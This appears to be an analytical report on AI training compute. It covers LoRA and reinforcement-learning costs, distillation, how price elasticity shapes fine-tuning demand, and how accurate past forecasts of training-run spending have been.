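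The number of trainable parameters in an adapter gives a rough estimate of how much data it can store. Thinking Machines cites evidence that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that language datasets contain about 1 bit per token. Memorising 100 million tokens would therefore take up to 50 million trainable parameters. Rank-16 adapters on every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama have slightly fewer, about 44 million. Adapters of the same rank on a larger model have more parameters, so they can store more. Learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorising the examples, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much less.

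Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a similar pattern on a clinical note-writing task. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning on up to 30,000 examples, or about 180 million tokens. Ranks 1 and 4 had fallen behind by that point.

LoRA does worse relative to full fine-tuning when the training resembles pre-training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews experiments by Biderman and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on code and mathematics. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning whether the training data was instruction examples or large amounts of ordinary text. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning only on the instruction examples. In another study in the review, which used a small model, LoRA scored about 2 points lower than full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 tasks. According to a critique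 the review cites, earlier reports that the methods were equally good had often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it.

Because LoRA limits what fine-tuning can change, it helps preserve what the model already knew. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes this benefit, but also that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise reports that LoRA keeps a model's predictions closer to the original's, while full fine-tuning fits the new examples more closely. A company teaching a model its house style may therefore prefer LoRA, while one teaching it a new language might not.

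Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different mathematical structure, even when the resulting models score equally. Newer variants of LoRA try to imitate full fine-tuning more closely. In *LoFT*, Tastan and colleagues adjust the optimiser's running averages to mirror those of a full update, and report a much smaller performance gap without making the model more expensive to run.

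Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, the model learns from every token, but in the form of reinforcement learning that the company tested, it gets one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores carried at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

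### Why reinforcement learning takes so much compute

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate a lot of text for each bit of information it learns. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so each attempt the developer trains the model on takes at least 8 FLOP per active parameter for every token.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the procedure for a model with 35 billion active parameters. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If almost none or more than 80% succeed, the system discards the problem, since attempts that all get similar scores teach the model little. Otherwise the model makes more attempts, for a total of 128, each up to 128,000 tokens long by the end of training. If all 128 reached that length, generating and training on them would take about 4.6e18 FLOP for a single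 mathematics problem, or about a ninth of the compute of the entire $80 fine-tuning job.

DeepSeek's published figures show what this added up to in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without worked examples of reasoning, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating examples for supervised training took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or the $294,000 mentioned earlier at $2 an hour. This total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

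*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. That percentage is consistent with DeepSeek's chip-hours for pre-training V3. The share of FLOP was probably lower, because chip utilisation is low during reinforcement learning.

### How close is it to pre-training?

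Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes this training as "at pretraining scale" but gives no FLOP figure.

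If xAI meant FLOP, that description is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's compute estimates. If Grok 4 reused Grok 3's base model, an equal amount of reinforcement learning would have brought the total to about 9e26 FLOP, well above the estimated 5e26. The figures fit better if xAI meant chip time. If pre-training ran at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 5%, equal chip-hours of reinforcement learning would have added only about 0.8e26 FLOP, for a total of 5.4e26. In that case, reinforcement learning would have doubled the cost of the model but increased its training compute by about a sixth.

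More recent disclosures also use different measures. *Olmo 3* reports that the team produced version 3.1 by continuing its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. That took about 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly a million for pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which describes a model from late 2025, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. It lists too little post-training compute as one reason open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks.

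*Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from its previous model without changing the base model. Post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Cursor gives neither amount in FLOP, so we can infer little about the size of the run from this comparison. Post-training would exceed pre-training more easily if the base model were small.

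| Model | Further training compared with pre-training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% | Chip-hours |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "At pretraining scale" | Not stated |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, December 2025 | about 11%, for the 21-day extension alone | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, late 2025 | More than 10% | Cost |
| Composer 1.5, early 2026 | More than 100% | Compute |

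Cursor's later models show that fine-tuning by outsiders isn't always small. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, continued its pre-training on data with a lot of code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5, from May 2026, uses the same base. In the formula for total demand, this work counts as outside fine-tuning, though it is much larger than the $80 job. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

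OpenAI prioritized post-training over a larger base model for a time. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the GPT-4o base model, and that post-training produced the improvements in OpenAI's models for 18 months. Epoch AI believes that when OpenAI developed GPT-5, extra compute brought better returns in post-training than in pre-training. But GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI couldn't expand post-training quickly enough to make up the difference.

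### Does more reinforcement learning keep helping?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance rises with compute. For a given model and set of training problems, they fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling and C is the compute used. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of its possible gain at ten times M, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that only to 99%.

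For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 100,000. A developer can therefore use an early fit to stop an unpromising run or justify a longer one. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while other common adjustments mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Finding such improvements also takes compute, and at least three-quarters of the study's GPU-hours went to work other than its longest run.

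Reinforcement learning also works better on a better base model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and the larger ones did better with the same compute. Rush reports that improving a base model's predictions during continued pre-training improved the results of later reinforcement learning. A developer that spends more on reinforcement learning therefore has reason to spend more on pre-training too, although it may reuse one base model for several releases.

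### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers as it would on any other text, so it skips the long search for successful answers. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. One pass over those tokens would take about 720 chip-hours for a 32-billion-parameter student, or $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 200 times as many chip-hours.

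Developers also distil their own models. For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then used their answers to train a single model. That model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. Microsoft AI combined three specialists in a similar way. It also used distillation to transfer what a model had learned to a newer base model without repeating the reinforcement learning. The student needed about a million worked answers to match the teacher, and using many more risked making its answers too uniform for it to keep improving.

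A student can also learn from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used one model as both teacher and student. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how the model's probabilities changed. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without seeing the list. This corrects the step that went wrong, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single score to the whole attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

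## Does cheaper fine-tuning raise or lower total demand?

Cheaper fine-tuning affects total training compute in four ways:

- Organisations run more fine-tuning jobs, although each job may use less compute than before.
- Some organisations adapt an existing model when they would otherwise have trained their own.
- Base models become useful for more purposes, which gives developers a reason to invest more in them.
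- Rivals can copy a good model more cheaply, which gives developers a reason to invest less.

The extra fine-tuning jobs and the abandoned training runs both involve little compute compared with the leading developers' R&D. The other two effects change those developers' budgets, and a 1% change there involves more compute than millions of ordinary fine-tuning jobs. Nobody has measured either of these two effects separately. But developers' spending has kept growing quickly while fine-tuning and copying became cheaper, so any reduction in spending has been smaller than the increases from other causes.

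### When cheaper jobs use more compute in total

The elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the number of fine-tuning jobs is proportional to price^(−ε). Suppose a better method reduces the compute that a job needs and the price falls in proportion. Total fine-tuning compute is the number of jobs times the compute per job, so it is proportional to

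price^(−ε) × price = price^(1−ε)

A lower price therefore raises the total only if ε is greater than 1. The table shows the effect of halving both the price and the compute per job.

| Elasticity | Number of jobs | Total fine-tuning compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as much |
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 1.41 times as much |

Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. If it outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

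The condition for total compute to rise is different when a job's price and compute don't fall together. If a job gets cheaper only because chip rents fall, it needs as much compute as before, so any extra jobs add to the total. LoRA is an intermediate case, because it saves a lot of memory but reduces the FLOP by only a third. Suppose the memory saving lets an organisation use simpler hardware, and the cost of the job halves. Total compute then changes by a factor of 0.67 × 2^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand for jobs. This factor is more than 1 if ε is above about 0.6.

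Compute is also only part of what a fine-tuning job costs. In the earlier example, a specialist's 1,000 handwritten examples cost more than $8,000 and the compute about $80. Halving the compute each job needs would therefore cut the total cost by only 0.5%. Even if each 1% fall in total cost brought in 3% more jobs, the number of jobs would rise by only 1.5%, and total fine-tuning compute would fall by almost half. A cheaper way to produce the examples would add many more jobs without reducing the compute each one needs.

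### How responsive are buyers to price?

There seems to be no direct estimate of ε for fine-tuning, so the evidence has to come from related markets. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies whose miners do useful calculations, collects estimates for rented cloud computers. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. Of two newer studies, one found about 0.5 and the other found 0.63 to 0.94, depending on the type of machine.

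Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand for tokens using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. The researchers compared these offers on the same day, which let them separate the effect of price from that of quality. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be below 1.

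Some of that response comes from users switching between sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They do not rule one out in the long run, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

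Evidence from large discounts in the summer of 2026 is similar. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's Terra model rose 5.6-fold with a discount of up to 60%, and daily use of its Luna model rose 13.8-fold with a discount of up to 90%. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But the two models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts started, so their use might have grown quickly anyway. About three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models.

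*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, finds that across models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison mixes price with quality, since better models usually cost more. Demirer and colleagues run into the same problem, and their estimate of price elasticity rises from 0.55 to 1.08 once they account for differences between models.

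These studies suggest that the short-run elasticity of demand for tokens is probably below 1 for the market as a whole. It may be lower still for fine-tuning, because a buyer also needs suitable data and someone to run the job. If so, a more efficient method would reduce total fine-tuning compute at first, though perhaps not once organisations found new uses for fine-tuning.

### How many jobs would it take?

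At today's scale, whether ε is above or below 1 hardly affects total demand. As calculated earlier, a million of the $80 jobs would add about 0.3% to the illustrative 1.6e28 total for 2025, or 0.5% to the lower total of 8.8e27. If the compute per job halved and ε were 1.5, the number of jobs would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million, which would add only another 0.1% to the larger total.

By contrast, an organisation that gives up one training run of 6.3e24 FLOP offsets 150,000 of these jobs. If the project's experiments would have used twice as much compute as the run, abandoning the whole project offsets 450,000 jobs.

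Reinforcement learning could change these proportions. The next table compares jobs by the cost of their chip time at $2 an hour, because utilisation varies too much to compare them reliably in FLOP. The middle row is the 9-billion-parameter web-search model described in the previous section. The last row is a hypothetical job as large as the final training run of DeepSeek-V3.

| Outside fine-tuning job | Compute cost | Jobs that would add 1% to $30 billion of R&D spending |
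|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | $79 | 3.8 million |
| Web-search model with reinforcement learning | about $3,550 | 84,000 |
| As large as DeepSeek-V3's final run | $5.6 million | 54 |

The largest fine-tuning jobs are plausible, since Cursor does heavy post-training on its Composer models. A few dozen companies training at that scale could add more to compute demand than millions of ordinary fine-tuners.

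Compute is also a much larger part of the cost of such jobs, so their number should depend more on what that compute costs. This cost may fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. For example, the DEEPRUBRIC research agent cost about an eighteenth as much to train as an earlier system. If compute use fell in the same proportion, organisations would have to train about 18 times as many agents to use as much compute as before.

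### Who fine-tunes, and who has stopped training?

A million fine-tuning jobs a year is an assumption, because no public source counts them. Tully, Redfern and colleagues surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies that use AI for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). The most common way to customise a model was to write better prompts, followed by retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were "still niche", though the report gives no percentage. Its publisher, Menlo Ventures, invests in Anthropic, which benefits when companies buy tokens instead of adapting open-weight models.

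Futurum's *AI Workload Priorities Diversify as Enterprises Push Compute Beyond Training* (2026) seems to contradict this. Running models was the main AI workload at only 35% of the organisations surveyed, and the others named fine-tuning or one of two kinds of training. But Futurum surveyed people who make decisions about AI infrastructure. Companies that only buy tokens have little infrastructure, so the survey probably overrepresents those that train or fine-tune. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* is closer to the Menlo survey, describing the flow of fine-tuned models from most enterprises as "a relative trickle".

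Spending gives a rough upper limit on compute for outside fine-tuning. Tully and colleagues estimate that $4.0 billion went to infrastructure for training and adapting models in 2025. If all of it had paid for outside fine-tuning at 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar, the compute would have equaled about 13% of the illustrative total. The real figure must be much lower, since the $4.0 billion includes spending by frontier developers.

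There is better evidence that companies have stopped building their own models. According to Forrester, Databricks stopped developing its DBRX model because costs stayed too high, and ServiceNow stopped updating its model to support other companies' models instead. Tully and colleagues found that companies built 47% of their AI applications themselves in 2024 and 24% in 2025. However, most of those applications never involved training a large model, and companies mainly replaced them with finished products. Better general-purpose models may explain the change just as well as cheaper fine-tuning.

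The number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and most of the newcomers specialised in open-weight models. Some organisations on the platform offer modified versions of other developers' models, so the count doesn't show how many train their own from scratch.

Even a large shift from training to fine-tuning would have a limited effect on total demand if it involved only small developers. If the developers of all fifty $18 million projects considered earlier fine-tuned instead, total demand would be about 3% lower.

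Fine-tuning can also lead to more training from scratch. Cursor built a business on fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, and is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Cheap fine-tuning let it attract customers and gain experience before it took on the cost of a full training run. Cursor is only one case, but a few companies that follow the same path could add more demand for compute than is lost when many small projects give up training from scratch.

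### The value of a base model

A developer earns more from a base model if more customers can use it. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that the price customers will pay for a token rises with the model's quality and falls with the number of tokens sold. In one version, each customer needs a minimum quality, so a better model can serve more customers. Fine-tuning could also add customers by making a base model good enough for a specialised task.

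Cheaper fine-tuning could also reduce the value of a better base model. If a company can fine-tune last year's model to do everything it needs, it has less reason to pay for this year's. The effect on investment depends on whether fine-tuning replaces the abilities of a base model or builds on them. The reinforcement-learning evidence in the previous section suggests that it builds on them, since larger or better-trained base models gave better results after the same kind of further training. But that evidence comes from demanding tasks like mathematics and coding, and a company that wants to sort customer emails may be satisfied with an old model.

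A simple model shows how a change in value affects a developer's budget. Suppose that a developer spends C on R&D compute and expects to earn V × C^a before paying for it, where V measures how much it can earn from a good model and a is between 0 and 1. Its profit is highest when

C = (a × V)^(1/(1−a))

If a is 0.3, an illustrative value, a 1% rise in V, the value of base models, raises the best budget by 1.4%. For the five leading developers, that increase is 2.3e26 FLOP, as much compute as 5.4 million ordinary fine-tuning jobs use. Copying lowers V, which reduces the best budget by the same formula. If fine-tuning raised V by 10% and copying then cut the result by 10%, V would end up 1% lower than it started and the budget 1.4% lower.

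V includes only what the developer can earn. The developer of a closed model can charge customers for fine-tuning it and for the tokens they buy afterwards, while the developer of an open-weight model earns nothing just for a download. In the Menlo survey, open-weight models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, so the companies with the largest training budgets are in a good position to profit from adaptation.

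Copying a model hurts its developer if customers switch to the copies, and the copies can be good. Epoch AI notes that users preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. It also cites Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, although distillation was only one of the reasons. Still, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, even though they were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. Many customers were willing to pay for something the tests didn't measure.

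The leading model on OpenRouter usually stayed on top for only a few months. A developer in that market has little time to recover the cost of a model, which should make it more cautious about each training run. But it also has to train the next model sooner if it wants to keep its customers. Copying could therefore raise or lower total compute, even though it clearly lowers the return on a single model.

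### What happened with GPT-5

More efficient post-training can shrink a final training run while a developer's total compute grows, as happened with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to higher returns from post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

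Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training could do as well, so the final run would cost $180 million less. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by $3–4 billion between 2024 and 2025, about twenty times that saving. The range reflects Epoch AI's different estimates for 2025.

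The new methods probably caused part of the increase. Scaling up post-training took many experiments, and OpenAI had to develop suitable training data and tasks. But OpenAI's compute spending was already growing quickly as it gained customers and investors, so cheaper post-training may not have caused all of it. Still, the example shows that a smaller final run is poor evidence of lower demand for training compute.

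The saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a tenth of pre-training, as in the $20 million example, at that rate it would match pre-training after four months and be ten times as large after eight. From then on, expanding post-training would cost almost as much as expanding the entire run by the same factor.

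### Cheaper AI and higher spending

Training has also become much more efficient over a longer period. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the compute needed to match earlier models falls by a mean of nearly 60-fold and a median of 16-fold a year, much faster than Epoch AI's estimate of threefold. The post's figures may be too high because they leave out closed models without good compute estimates. For example, if OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the later improvement was smaller than it appears.

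Developers did not respond to better algorithms by spending less. With threefold progress in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in price-performance, the price of a given training result falls about fourfold a year. The cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year over a similar period. If the lower price were the only cause, the elasticity would be

ε = 1 + ln(3.5) ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 1.9

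That is probably too high, because growing revenue and outside finance would have raised spending even without better algorithms, and the calculation can't separate these causes. It does show that developers don't just train to a fixed level of performance and keep the savings.

The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

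Spending on AI rose even as prices fell. Tully and colleagues estimate that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, 3.2 times as much as in 2024. Many customers used the lower prices to buy better models, so the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers also gave models larger tasks. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the number of tokens coding agents used per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The study could not isolate how much of that increase lower prices caused, because more capable models also attract more complex work.

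*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models is virtually unlimited as long as more compute improves their answers. But price elasticity depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, and it can be below 1 even for customers who always want better answers. Recent evidence is mixed. Token prices plunged in 2026, yet growth in customers' spending slowed sharply.

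The rise in spending on AI use is only an analogy for what might happen to spending on fine-tuning. The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model after someone else has paid to train it. Users can benefit from cheaper tokens immediately, but fine-tuners first need data, a way to test the result and a task the original model does badly. Cheaper and better general-purpose models can also remove the need to fine-tune, because a good prompt may be enough.

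## How accurate were earlier forecasts?

In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Five years later, the largest known run used about one-eightieth of the compute this trend implied. Forecasts of what a developer would pay for one run have been more accurate.

Five forecasts have shaped the debate. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the trend in training compute, and Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford to sustain it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much developers would be willing to spend on a single training run. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) argued that costs and chip shortages would soon force a slowdown. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by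 2027.

| Forecast | What it measured | Assumption about spending | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | Compute of the largest single runs | No dollar figure; more chips if the incentive is strong enough | 3.4-month doubling could continue for several years | 5.2-month doubling since 2020 |
| Carey, July 2018 | Compute cost of the largest experiment, including preliminary tests | At most $20 billion for a company or $200 billion for the US government | The trend can last at most 3.5–10 years | Growth slowed when runs cost a few million dollars |
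| Cotra, 2020 | Compute cost of the most expensive run, released or not | Doubles every six months until 2025 | $1 billion in 2025 | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Cloud price of the largest run | $13 billion for one model is improbable in the near term | The trend breaks by about the start of 2025 | Growth slowed, but costs kept rising |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Amortised hardware and energy cost of the largest run | Grows 2.4-fold a year | About $1 billion by the start of 2027 | No public estimate above $490 million so far |

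### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's data ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself Go. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between the two. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) reports that the original post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure Carey used. A 3.4-month doubling time means growth of about 11.5-fold a year.

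OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years but that cost would eventually limit it. Greg Brockman was bolder in his testimony to a US House committee, which Carey quotes. He said OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technologies.

Growth fell behind well before then. On the trend line that Lohn and Musser use, the largest model should have taken 1.7e24 FLOP to train when GPT-3 came out in 2020. GPT-3 took 3.1e23 FLOP, about eight months behind the line. By March 2023 the line had reached about 1.6e27 FLOP, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1e25. The line rises 11.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth since 2020. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 60.

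The forecast also depends on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6e23 FLOP, far above the same trend line. Extending the 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero would have overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of more than 4,000.

OpenAI's own account helps explain why the trend couldn't last. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for less than a week. Until 2014 most large results used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 they used 10 to 100. Then new methods let developers spread one job over many more chips. Doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, would have increased compute only sevenfold over the period. Most of the remaining 40,000-fold increase came from using more chips and spending more money. A developer can make that increase cheaply when it starts with two GPUs, but repeating it from a cluster of thousands of chips would cost far more than any company has.

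### Growth that nobody could afford

Carey turned this problem into a deadline. If spending on one experiment has a ceiling, the time left is

years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute use was growing tenfold in about a year, but compute was also getting cheaper, so a tenfold rise in cost would take 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a company would reach its spending ceiling of $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach its ceiling of 1% of GDP in five to six years. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper could add three or four years to these estimates.

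An error in Carey's footnotes makes the times 7–9% too long, but this hardly matters. Even a tenfold error in the ceiling or the starting cost moves the deadline by little more than a year. The growth rate matters much more. At the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, costs would take six years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion.

Lohn and Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with Google's cloud prices. If the trend had continued, a training run would have cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

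Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, which was probably an overestimate. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every such chip in the world for three years. They therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected it already had.

Both papers were right that such fast growth would end. But cost can't have slowed it in 2020, because Lohn and Musser put the likely cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million, less than 1/4,000 of Carey's ceiling for a company. Communication between chips may have limited growth more, and Lohn and Musser considered it arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The slowdown may also partly reflect how unusually large AlphaGo Zero was.

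Lohn and Musser's estimates for particular models were more accurate than the trend line because they used equations relating a model's size to the compute it needs. For a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, they estimated at least 3.9e25 FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so the close match may be partly luck. They also estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, or about 4.3e26 FLOP, and cost over $2 billion. That is close to the compute estimate for Grok 4, which cost about a quarter as much.

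### What developers were willing to pay

Cotra directly forecast willingness to pay for a training run. Hadshar quotes the reasoning in Cotra's report and compares it with later forecasts. Cotra guessed that the most compute-intensive unreleased model in 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million. She forecast that spending on one run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years to $100 billion in 2040. Spending would eventually level off at 1% of the largest country's GDP, a limit she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

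Cotra also checked whether companies had the money. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Cotra expected several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a training run even if earlier models had produced only promising research and modest revenue.

The $490 million cost estimate for Grok 4 is about half of Cotra's figure, and slightly less than half after adjusting for inflation. The forecast may have been closer than this comparison suggests, because Grok 4's estimated compute would cost more than $490 million at typical utilisation.

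Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that the report's growth rates for spending and compute per dollar were both close to what happened. Cotra's large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the review puts the real improvement at 200% a year. This error made Cotra's forecast of human-level AI much too late, but it didn't affect the spending forecast.

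Forecasters with two more years of evidence were less accurate. A 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants included a question about how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports that one team's median forecast was $25 million. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost about $70 million at rental prices.

The participants' arguments for low spending sounded reasonable at the time. Training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, technology companies were cutting budgets, and training text looked scarce. One comment cited Carey's deadline and noted that, if the trend continued, costs would soon exceed even the biggest companies' budgets. That was a good reason to expect slower growth, but it didn't mean spending would stay near $10 million.

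Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023 and extended their growth rate of 2.4 times per year, which gives about $310 million for July 2025. Grok 4 cost about $350 million by their amortisation method, so the forecast for that date was close, about 11% too low.

The $1 billion forecast is for the start of 2027, which is a few weeks away. The confidence interval for the growth rate, 2.0- to 2.9-fold, implies a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion, and no public estimate has reached $560 million. A developer may well have spent more than $1 billion without disclosing it, in which case the forecast would be right but hard to confirm.

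An earlier forecast was about as accurate, though it assumed slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million (90% confidence interval: $55 million to $1.5 billion) and assumed that costs would then grow about 1.6-fold a year. Grok 4's cost was close to the central estimate, but one run in 2025 isn't enough to tell whether that growth rate was right.

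Forecasters with inside knowledge weren't always more accurate. As Cottier and colleagues note, Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. The final training run for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had an estimated amortised cost of about $390 million, though Amodei may have been counting more than that type of cost.

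### One run is not all of demand

Even a perfect forecast of the largest training run would have left out most of the demand for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Some forecasters saw this difference but underestimated it. OpenAI chose to measure compute per model because it thought this was most likely to track how powerful the best models were, and it noted that most neural-network compute went to inference. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 was higher, at about 6, even when measured in FLOP, although that figure also includes research for later models.

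Cotra expected a whole project, including salaries and data, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. Cotra's $1 billion forecast for a run in 2025 therefore implies a project cost of $2 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI spent around $8–9 billion on R&D compute that year, which is within the range only because Cotra's estimate for the run was high.

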